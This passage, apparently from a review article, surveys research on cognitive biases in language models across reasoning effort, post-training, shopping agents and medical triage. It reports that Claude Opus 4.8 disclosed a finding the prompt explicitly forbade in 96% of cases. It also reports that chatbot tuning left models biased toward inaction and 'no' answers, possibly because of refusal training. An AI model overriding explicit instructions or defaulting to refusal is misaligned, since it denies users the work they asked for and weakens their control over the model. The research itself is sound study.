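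Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply the values they learned in post-training, which cover stereotypes about people but not words like "cause". This explanation fits the results, but the comparison behind it is weak. The study tested 15 stereotypes but only one set of eight neutral words, and reasoning had no significant effect on five of the stereotypes either, including the one about skin tone, where it made almost no difference. Testing several more sets of neutral words would show whether the difference is between social and other associations.

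A model may also score lower only because it has recognised the test. A model that detects names next to words about careers and families could divide the words evenly and still rely on the stereotype when it evaluates a job application. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may simply produce lower scores on this particular task.

### Other experiments that vary reasoning effort

In *BiasTrace* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also gave fewer biased answers to questions about social stereotypes at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Its reasoning averaged only 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, and at least half of the low-effort responses contained no reasoning. As with Claude in Kraishan's experiment, this is closer to a comparison of some reasoning with none than to a test of long deliberation.

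Reasoning can also introduce stereotypes. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that social bias can build up over a long chain of thought, although switching reasoning off completely made the models perform worse. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) raises the similar concern that reasoning may only change how outside influences affect the choices of agents that use websites.

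*Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how much models' own values influenced their answers, shows why it matters whether the experimenter or the model controls the length of the reasoning. On eight of nine estimation questions, Claude Opus 4.7's answers were less biased when its reasoning was longer. The paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevented the bias, because a model's values may also affect how many estimates it makes before settling on one. On two other tasks, the researchers raised the effort setting themselves, and the bias fell. Those results are better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce at least this kind of bias.

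In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, raising the effort setting did little to reduce position bias in forced choices. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 chose the same option 34% of the time in one position and 62% in the other. At the highest of the five settings, the figures were 37% and 62%.

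## Comparisons of models at different stages of training

Testing the same model before and after post-training can help show where a bias comes from. If the base model already has the bias, post-training did not create it. If the bias appears only afterwards, post-training either created it or brought out a tendency the base model already had.

Models at different stages of training are hard to compare because a base model may not respond to a question by answering it. If it picks options roughly at random, its average bias score will be close to zero, so a low score is weak evidence of unbiased reasoning unless the model can do the task.

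Some researchers measure how well each version of a model predicts what people did, and they find that post-training makes models less like people. Others measure whether a model's own answers shift as people's do, and several of them find that post-training adds human biases. Because the two groups measure different things, their findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Predicting people's responses

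Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it did not. One participant wrongly pressed R for "seaplane", and a model scores well if it predicts that mistake.

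For each response, the model reads the transcript up to that point and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The score is a loss, so lower is better:

loss = −ln P(the person's actual response)

Suppose a model gives one response a probability of 0.6 and another a probability of 0.2. The losses are

−ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51

−ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

and their average is 1.06. The loss is zero only if the model was certain of what the person would do, and it grows quickly as the probability approaches zero.

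Binz and colleagues compared post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their base models and found that post-training made the predictions worse. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.14 for training in reasoning, 0.11 for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and 0.07 for training that lets a model process images. These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. But the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

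The prompt format does not seem to explain the result. Binz and colleagues left out the special markers that usually surround each turn in an assistant's training conversations, which might have put the assistants at a disadvantage, but the assistants did even worse with the markers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) gave each model its usual format and had it predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In games with several rounds, base models won 213 comparisons with their post-trained versions, 9.7 times as many as they lost.

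Base models predict people better than their instruction-tuned versions do, and the gap has widened in newer models. It was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the instruction-tuned models may also have improved, but more slowly.

The loss of fit was largest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation would fit the results on reasoning, but the researchers did not test it by measuring particular biases before and after training.

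### Less varied answers

Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, while people's answers vary. This alone could raise the loss. Suppose that 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and that a base model predicts exactly those proportions. Its average loss is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If post-training raises the probability of A to 95%, the average loss becomes

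−(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) ≈ 1.23

The loss has almost doubled, although both models consider A the more likely choice.

To check for this, Binz and colleagues used experiments with a fixed set of choices and counted how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. Greater certainty alone should not change this figure, which would be 60% for both models in the example. The figure was lower for the post-trained models, so post-training must have changed which answers the models give the highest probability. Greater certainty may still account for part of the higher loss, but the test does not show how much.

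### Why a good fit does not show a shared bias

A model can predict people's responses well without sharing their biases. In a hypothetical anchoring test, people choose between a high and a low budget. The table compares their choices with the predictions of two made-up models.

| | High budget, control version | High budget, treatment version | Shift | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 70% | 20 points | |
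| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.67 |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 0.86 |

Model B shifts exactly as much as people do, but its loss is higher because it underestimates how often people choose the high budget in both versions. Model A fits better even though the anchor has no effect on it. Similarly, a model whose fit gets worse after post-training may have lost a bias, gained one or exaggerated one.

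The transcripts also include the person's earlier responses, which a bias test does not provide, so a model can use in-context learning to pick up that person's habits. Psych-201 covers far more than biases. In many of its experiments, for example, people learn by trial and error which option gives the best reward. An average over all the experiments is therefore weak evidence about anchoring or framing.

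### Centaur

Post-training can also improve a model's predictions of people, depending on what it rewards. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about ten million responses from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks outside that training set, its fit to people's responses improved by an average effect size of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10.

Centaur's developers said that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, but critics have published counterexamples. Because the developers trained Centaur to predict human behaviour, its correct predictions do not show where an ordinary assistant's biases come from.

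### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for belief bias and two effects on preferences by measuring their choices before and after post-training.

One of the biases tested was the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. In the control version, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the share of treatment answers that choose the $3,000 minus the share of control answers that do so. If the shares were 90% and 70%, the score would be 0.20.

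To measure belief bias, Itzhak and colleagues took a model's accuracy on arguments whose believability agreed with their logic, such as valid arguments with believable conclusions, and subtracted its accuracy on similar arguments about invented things, such as "All zint are thade". A positive score means the model judged arguments more accurately when its beliefs pointed to the right answer.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
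|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-002) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The scores rose after post-training in all three families. Results were less consistent for the decoy effect, in which adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes people more likely to choose that original option. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product but −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one. Flan-T5 had chosen the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so its score in the second test could hardly have risen above zero.

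Some base models may have scored low for bias only because they could not do the tasks. A model that guesses whether arguments are valid will be equally inaccurate on believable and invented ones, and will score zero for belief bias. On the decoy test, the base version of GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, those that judged arguments more accurately were also more biased. A model may need some ability to judge arguments before their believability can distort its judgments.

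Itzhak and colleagues also scored tuned and base models differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but for base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers and corrected for any general preference for one of them. In a small check, applying the correction to tuned models made little difference.

Itzhak and colleagues also added a few unrelated examples to the prompt to show the models the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. This raised the base Mistral model's score on the certainty effect from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. In this case, instruction tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that was already there. But the other base models' scores stayed low, so the format does not explain the whole difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

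### Swapping the tuning data

A bias that instruction tuning brings out could come from the instruction data or from what the base model had already learned. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three of the same researchers separated these explanations by swapping the instruction data between two base models.

The researchers used two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. They then tested the trained models for 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery by Malberg and colleagues. The scores should have been similar among models trained on the same instruction data if that data determined the biases, or among models built on the same base if pretraining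 did.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured the distances between the points. Models with the same base were 1.18 units apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, so sharing a base made them about 11% closer. Sharing instruction data made them only about 4% closer (1.24 against 1.28), which was not significant. In a scenario-by-scenario comparison, both effects were significant, but the base model still had the larger effect. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

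The direction of some biases also depended mainly on the base model. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, the reverse of the human biases, while T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50, in the human direction. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive ones. The researchers infer that the base models had latent biases that show up in answers only after tuning.

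An 11% difference in distance is modest, though, and what is attributed to pretraining may partly reflect architecture or size, since OLMo and T5 differ in both. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have limited how much the instruction data could change the models. The results for Llama 2 and Mistral partly address that concern, because their developers had trained all the parameters.

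In the repeated training runs, a model's score on a bias also varied with the random seed. It might be close to zero with one seed and much higher with another. A study that compares one base model with one tuned version could mistake this variation for an effect of tuning.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

Post-training can also add biases that people barely have. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

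Asking the same question in opposite ways can reveal this second bias. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. If a model answers "no" 70% of the time when asked whether to leave the call, it recommends leaving 30% of the time. If it answers "no" 50% of the time when asked whether to stay, it recommends leaving 50% of the time. The wording alone changes its advice by 20 percentage points. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

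Omission bias affected the models' generosity too. When the altruistic choice meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job you hate that helps many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average. When it required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues tested the base model of Llama 3.1, its chatbot version, and Centaur, a version further trained on millions of responses from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version had both biases and the other two had neither. The base model could have been answering at random, but that is less likely for Centaur, given its training. Because Centaur's further training didn't produce the biases, the cause is probably something specific to training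 for chatbots.

Maier told Dolan that the biases come from training models to behave as the company and its users think a chatbot should. A more specific possibility is that rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests makes it favour "no" more generally, but the comparison cannot test this. It also covers only one family of models.

### Copying reported behaviour

Two of Yechiam and Tarabeih's four imitation studies, described earlier, dealt with loss aversion. The other two used the invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and also tested whether models would still copy people when it cost them money.

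In the first study, the models were told that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, both options were worth the same, and the models favored the popular currency. In 37.5% of runs, they took the sure amount only when it was in that currency. This fell to 17% when the sure amount was 5, so the models copied people less often when doing so meant accepting half the lottery's value.

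The effect was still large (0.72) in the second study, where people had simply taken the larger amount. The paper gives the first study's effect as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, so it is unclear in which study the models copied people more.

How the prompt described the behaviour also mattered. When it described invented participants, the loss-aversion coefficient differed between the loss-averse and gain-seeking conditions by about 0.8 for Qwen and less than 0.2 for GPT-4o. When it contained abstracts of real papers, GPT-4o shifted far more than Qwen. A whole paper reporting strong loss aversion affected GPT-4o less than the paper's abstract alone, with coefficients of 1.52 and 1.79. When GPT-4o answered questions about all the coin tosses together instead of one by one, it copied people only where the possible gain and loss were equal.

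These studies cannot show whether models learn biases in the same way during training, because the reports appeared only in the prompt. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a base model, include papers on loss aversion in the data for only one, and compare the results.

### Why post-training both removes and adds biases

The results appear to conflict partly because the measures differ. In Psych-201, any departure from people's responses raises the loss, whether the model has become more rational or has picked up a new habit. For example, a chatbot that often answers "no" regardless of the question is both less like people and more biased.

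The effect of training also depends on the model's starting point. Many early base models answered too erratically to show a bias. Once instruction tuning made them answer the question, they also began to make human-like errors. Later training could then correct some of these errors, which would fit Hagendorff and colleagues' finding that intuitive mistakes largely disappeared between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

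Even so, later training does not reduce every bias. Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-4 with davinci-003, giving each model one example of the format. GPT-4 showed a weaker certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly less belief bias, but a stronger decoy effect when the decoy favoured the more expensive product (0.38 against 0.00). Itzhak and colleagues note that GPT-4's training included mathematical problems meant to improve its reasoning. Such problems have correct answers that developers can reward, whereas a choice between two phones that differ in price and quality has no correct answer. Similarly, Bini and colleagues found that newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs and more human-like on questions about preferences.

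This explanation predicts that belief bias will first rise and then fall during post-training, while biases in preferences may keep rising. Researchers could test it by following one open model through pretraining, instruction tuning and reasoning training. They would have to score every stage the same way, show base models the task format and repeat the training with several random seeds.

### Biases in a model's activations

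Huang and colleagues looked for biases in the internal activations of finished models. Their classifiers averaged 97.8% accuracy across four groups of biases in distinguishing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that warned against it.

In a first version of the experiment, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate because they had learned to detect an extra instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the unbiased prompts. Huang and colleagues therefore gave both kinds of prompt similar instructions that differed only in their advice about the shortcut. The classifiers may still be detecting that advice, so their high accuracy does not show that a model's activations look the same when it makes a biased choice without any advice.

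Changing the activations gives stronger evidence about causes. Huang and colleagues took the average activations for prompts that encouraged the shortcut and subtracted the average for those that warned against it. The difference is a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they changed its activations h to

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. This cut biased responses by more than a quarter.

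The evidence that v represents a particular bias is weaker. Random directions also reduced biased responses, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked almost as well on the others. The method may therefore work partly by disturbing the model's usual way of answering.

Huang and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they could not tell at which stage of training the biases arose. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version could link a bias to a stage of training and a part of the model. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) searches fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for the layers responsible for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. It also tests whether altering activations in chosen layers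 can reduce the effect without retraining.

Changing the activations can also damage a model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues tested this on 25 benchmarks in areas such as medicine, reasoning and general knowledge. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen lost 19 points when the researchers targeted biases in judgment, such as anchoring, and 10.8 points when they targeted biases in how it processed information, such as a preference for whichever option came first. Targeting these biases required a much stronger change to Qwen's activations than targeting social stereotypes or biases in answering survey questions, which lowered its score by about one point or less.

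## Agents and professional decisions

In most of the tests so far, including the financial ones, researchers asked a model about an imaginary situation and scored its answer. Models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks such as buying groceries on a website, and they advise people about their health. Researchers have begun to test whether similar biases appear in these uses, mostly with simulated shops and invented patients.

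### A simulated grocery shop

A nudge is a design feature that steers people's choices without removing any options. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested two common nudges on shopping agents: a default nudge, which preselects a product, and a social-influence nudge, which shows the shopper what other customers think of a product.

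Each agent used a web browser to shop for a meal with friends. The shop sold two products for each of six kinds of food and drink, such as tomatoes, bread and milk. A third of the agents saw no nudge. Another third found one product of each pair already selected, and the rest saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. Each product was the nudged one for half of the agents, so the nudged product would get 50% of the choices if the nudge had no effect.

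The experiment used 600 agents on each of six models, half with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. The 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices. The table shows how often they chose the nudged product.

| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer-satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

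Both nudges had very large effects. Averaged over the two reasoning settings, selecting a product in advance multiplied the odds of choosing it by 8.7, and the label multiplied them by 37. High reasoning effort roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the default, whereas Kraishan found no overall decline in bias with reasoning in vignettes. It also multiplied the odds of following the label by 1.71. That sounds like a large increase, but the odds were already about 27 to 1 without reasoning and rose to about 46 to 1:

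27 / (27 + 1) ≈ 96.4%

46 / (46 + 1) ≈ 97.9%

The increase was therefore only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Large and small models

Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the share of choices for the nudged product, first with reasoning off and then with high reasoning effort. The Gemini figures for the label were calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

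| Model | Size | Default | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Large | 84% → 73% | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Large | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Small | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Small | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 100% → 99% | 97% → 100% |

Reasoning eliminated the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It reliably strengthened the label's effect only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large models nearly always followed the label even without reasoning, so the label's effect could hardly increase.

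Overall, defaults influenced the small models more, multiplying the odds by 16 compared with 4.6 for the large ones. The label influenced the large models more, multiplying the odds by 108 compared with 18 for the small ones. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as tentative. The study tested only three models of each size, and all the choices came from the same six product pairs.

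### Shoppers and their agents

The experiment closely follows one that Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues ran on people in *Who can be nudged?* (2021). In two studies with 1,561 participants, both nudges affected what people bought. Need for cognition, a person's tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, made only some difference. Halimeh and colleagues report that less reflective people were slightly more influenced by defaults, and that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than people had.

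The agents may have responded more strongly because they had less reason to prefer either product. A person may like one kind of bread better, but the agents received no information about their user's tastes or budget. An agent loses little by keeping the default when both products seem equally good. A stricter test of bias would give agents a clear preference and then nudge them towards the other product.

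Like the 80% in the library vignette, the label may also be a useful hint, since high customer satisfaction is a reason to buy a product. If so, the increase with reasoning is not an increase in bias. Telling the model that a coin toss decided the label would test this.

### Do agents have two kinds of thinking?

Halimeh and colleagues interpret the results through dual-process theory, in which they take defaults to act on fast, automatic processing and social information to act on slow, reflective processing. On this view, more reasoning should weaken the effect of defaults and strengthen the effect of the label, and on average it did. Psychologists have not settled whether nudges work this way in people. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, describe a debate over whether nudges mainly affect people who are not thinking rationally.

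To check that the reasoning setting changed how much the models deliberated, Halimeh and colleagues had them count letters, a task that takes effort. The models answered 80.3% of the questions correctly with reasoning off and 99.3% with high reasoning effort. The improvement was largest on invented words, whose answers the models could not have memorised. For example, GPT-5.4 never counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly in 100 attempts without reasoning, but always did with it.

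The check was less successful for Claude. Both Claude models answered every question correctly at both settings, and with reasoning off they usually spelled out the word in their visible answer. Turning off a model's separate reasoning therefore does not always stop it from working step by step. This may be one reason the setting had little effect on how Claude responded to defaults.

Letter counting shows that the setting can change performance on a task that needs deliberation, but not that the two nudges work through different processes. A simpler explanation is that an agent that compares products more carefully gives more weight to information about quality and less to which box is already ticked. The dual-process account also fits poorly with the results for agents that did not reason. If they relied on automatic processing, defaults should have influenced them more than the label did,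 but on average the label influenced them more.

### Models that choose without writing

A newer kind of model, called a decision model, gives each available option a probability without generating any text, including written reasoning. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on an adapted version of the grocery experiment: Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. At each step, the model received the page's text and a list of things to click, and the software clicked the option with the highest probability.

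| Model | Default | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

Without a nudge, the models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. All three followed the default more often than the label, as dual-process theory would predict for a system that does not deliberate. Kaltenpoth and colleagues contrast this with language-model agents at high reasoning effort, which followed the label more often than the default. But those agents did the same with reasoning off, so a lack of reasoning cannot fully explain why the three models followed the default more often. The two experiments also differed slightly in their instructions and software.

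The default may also have made the task shorter for decision models. A model that moved to the next page with a product already selected would count as following the default, even if it never compared the two products. Requiring agents to click on a product in every condition would remove this advantage.

### Findings that nobody asked about

People concentrating on one thing can miss something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit. In another, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

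Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task makes models leave out dangerous findings. Each of 64 written scan descriptions mentioned a lung nodule and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models almost always reported the life-threatening one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the other finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four mentioned the other finding.

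Three stronger models differed even more on 24 of the scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when given a narrow task, although only nine of its scenarios produced usable pairs of answers for the detailed work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83% to 96% of the time, and once wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" the finding. Even when the prompt explicitly forbade reporting the finding, it did so in 96% of cases. Reasoning was not enough to prevent omissions, which also depended heavily on how readily a model went beyond its instructions.

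The models also failed to mention things in pictures. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. The two Claude models mentioned the star in about half of their counting answers.

One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause people to miss the gorilla. But people who miss it typically say afterwards that they did not see it, and these models were not asked. A model might register the star and leave it out because the user asked only about ribs. Claude's comment about the collapsed lung shows that a model can mention both a finding and the instruction to omit it. The comparison with people is therefore stronger for failing to report something than for failing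 to notice it.

Another result suggests that overloaded attention is not the cause. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models almost never reported the other finding. If attention were the problem, they should have missed it even more often when asked more questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in none of its answers to one question and 88% of its answers to three. Its answers may have had more room for extra information, since the models wrote longer responses to more questions. The OpenAI models did not improve.

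A second model can catch such omissions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed GPT-4o mini's reports for missing findings, the two together reported the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios. The reviewer also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 scenarios that contained no such finding.

### Medical advice

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, for a form of anchoring. They wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race, sex and access to care. Half of the versions also included a comment that might mislead the model, such as a friend saying the problem was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

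In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 8 in 240 to 32 in 240. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7, after allowing for differences between vignettes. Calculated directly from the totals, the ratio is smaller:

(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The share of changed recommendations rose by 10 percentage points, but 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the comment had no significant effect in urgent cases with one correct answer. The tool recommended too little urgency in 13.4% of responses with a comment and 17.9% without one.

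The direction of the effect is less clear because the paper pools reassuring comments with false alarms. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 shifted towards less urgent care. Matching each change to the comment in its prompt would show whether the advice moved towards what the friend or relative had said.

The way a test collects answers can also change its results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases, without the comments, to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses with the original prompt, but in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which scorers had to classify as either "within 24–48 hours"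 or "emergency department now". In an earlier test with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely.

On medical exam questions, too, misleading cues affect some models much more than others. *HALF* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 92% correctly without such cues and lost an average of only 1.9 percentage points with them. DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points when the cue concerned how frequent a diagnosis was. o4-mini is a reasoning model, but reasoning may not explain its advantage. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama and Qwen models with their reasoning versions on 1,273 vignettes and concluded that reasoning did not protect against these biases.

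### Doctors' priorities

Models can also reproduce a professional habit more strongly than the professionals do. Earlier research had found that doctors gave too little priority to lifestyle advice, given how many years of life it could add. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 doctors had answered in 2017. It asked which preventive services, such as screening or diet advice, they would discuss with two patients during a long or a short visit.

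The models ranked the services much as the doctors had, with an average correlation of 0.83. For lifestyle services on which doctors disagreed, 38% of the doctors' ratings were high, compared with 8.8% of the models'. Reasoning models matched the doctors' rankings more closely than the other models did.

Avnat and colleagues told the models to answer as particular doctors and to follow the guidelines of May 2017, so the results do not show that the models would give the same advice in their own role. Some models chose services that added more years of life on average than the doctors' choices did, partly because the models chose fewer services. Picking only the most valuable services raises the average even if it leaves out others that would help.

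### Simulations and real use

All these experiments were simulations. ChatGPT Health is a real product, but the patients were invented, and the grocery purchases were simulated. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by studying multi-turn conversations in which patients favoured a particular diagnosis, but these were also simulated.

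Records of real use exist for some medical tools. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offered both a questionnaire and a language-model chat in 2025. The logs include symptoms, recommended urgency and what users planned to do next. The study was observational, so it does not test for cognitive bias. If users who mentioned a friend's reassurance received less urgent advice, they might have been less ill.

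A shopping site could run a real test by randomly choosing which product to preselect when agents buy for customers. It would need to record the customer's instructions, the page the agent saw, the model and its reasoning setting, the final choice, and whether the customer kept the product. Doing the same for people who shop for themselves would allow a direct comparison between agents and people.

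Misleading real patients at random would be unethical. Researchers could instead use messages that consenting patients had already sent, and give a model each message with and without a friend's comment. The patients' later diagnoses would show which recommendations had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

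## Whether the psychological tasks support the comparison

Almost every experiment described so far gives a model a task from psychology and compares its answers with people's. That comparison can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Psychologists may have overestimated the human effect, or the answer they call wrong may be defensible. The model may have had easier or harder conditions than people had. Even under matched conditions, a task may measure different things in people and models.

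### Is the human finding sound?

Few of these findings have been checked as thoroughly as verbal overshadowing. Schooler (2014), who ran the original experiment with Engstler-Schooler, says the effect is sometimes difficult to replicate. Earlier studies also contained more significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that null results often went unpublished. Alogna and colleagues therefore had many laboratories repeat the bank-robbery experiment with the same video and instructions, following plans each had registered in advance.

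The organisers ran two versions because of a mistake. In their first protocol, participants described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. In the experiment they meant to copy, the unrelated task came first and people described the robber just before the line-up. When a laboratory noticed the error, the organisers added a second round in the intended order, before anyone had analysed the first.

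| Order of events | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, puzzle, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Video, puzzle, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. In the first version, the effect was detectable only in the pooled data. No single laboratory's result was clearly different from zero, so anyone who had counted successes and failures would have concluded that the effect did not exist.

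A small human effect makes it hard to say whether a model reproduces it. Suppose a model identifies about 60% of faces correctly, and researchers give it 500 problems with each of two prompts, as Liu and colleagues did. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. A loss would have to reach about 6 points to stand out from chance, so a model could lose the same 4 points as people and appear unaffected. A very large loss is no better as a match. When the candidates had different descriptions, GPT-4o lost 29 points by describing the face first, which is well outside both human intervals.

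The timing of the models' task matches neither human version. A model described the face right after seeing it and right before choosing, with the picture still in the prompt, whereas both human versions included a 20-minute delay.

Another reason to doubt the comparison is that describing a face may make people more reluctant to choose, in addition to or instead of damaging their memory. Among people who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely than the others to say that the robber was not in the line-up rather than pick the wrong person. Alogna and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the robber was always in the line-up. Liu and colleagues asked models which of five faces matched, a question that leaves little room for such reluctance.

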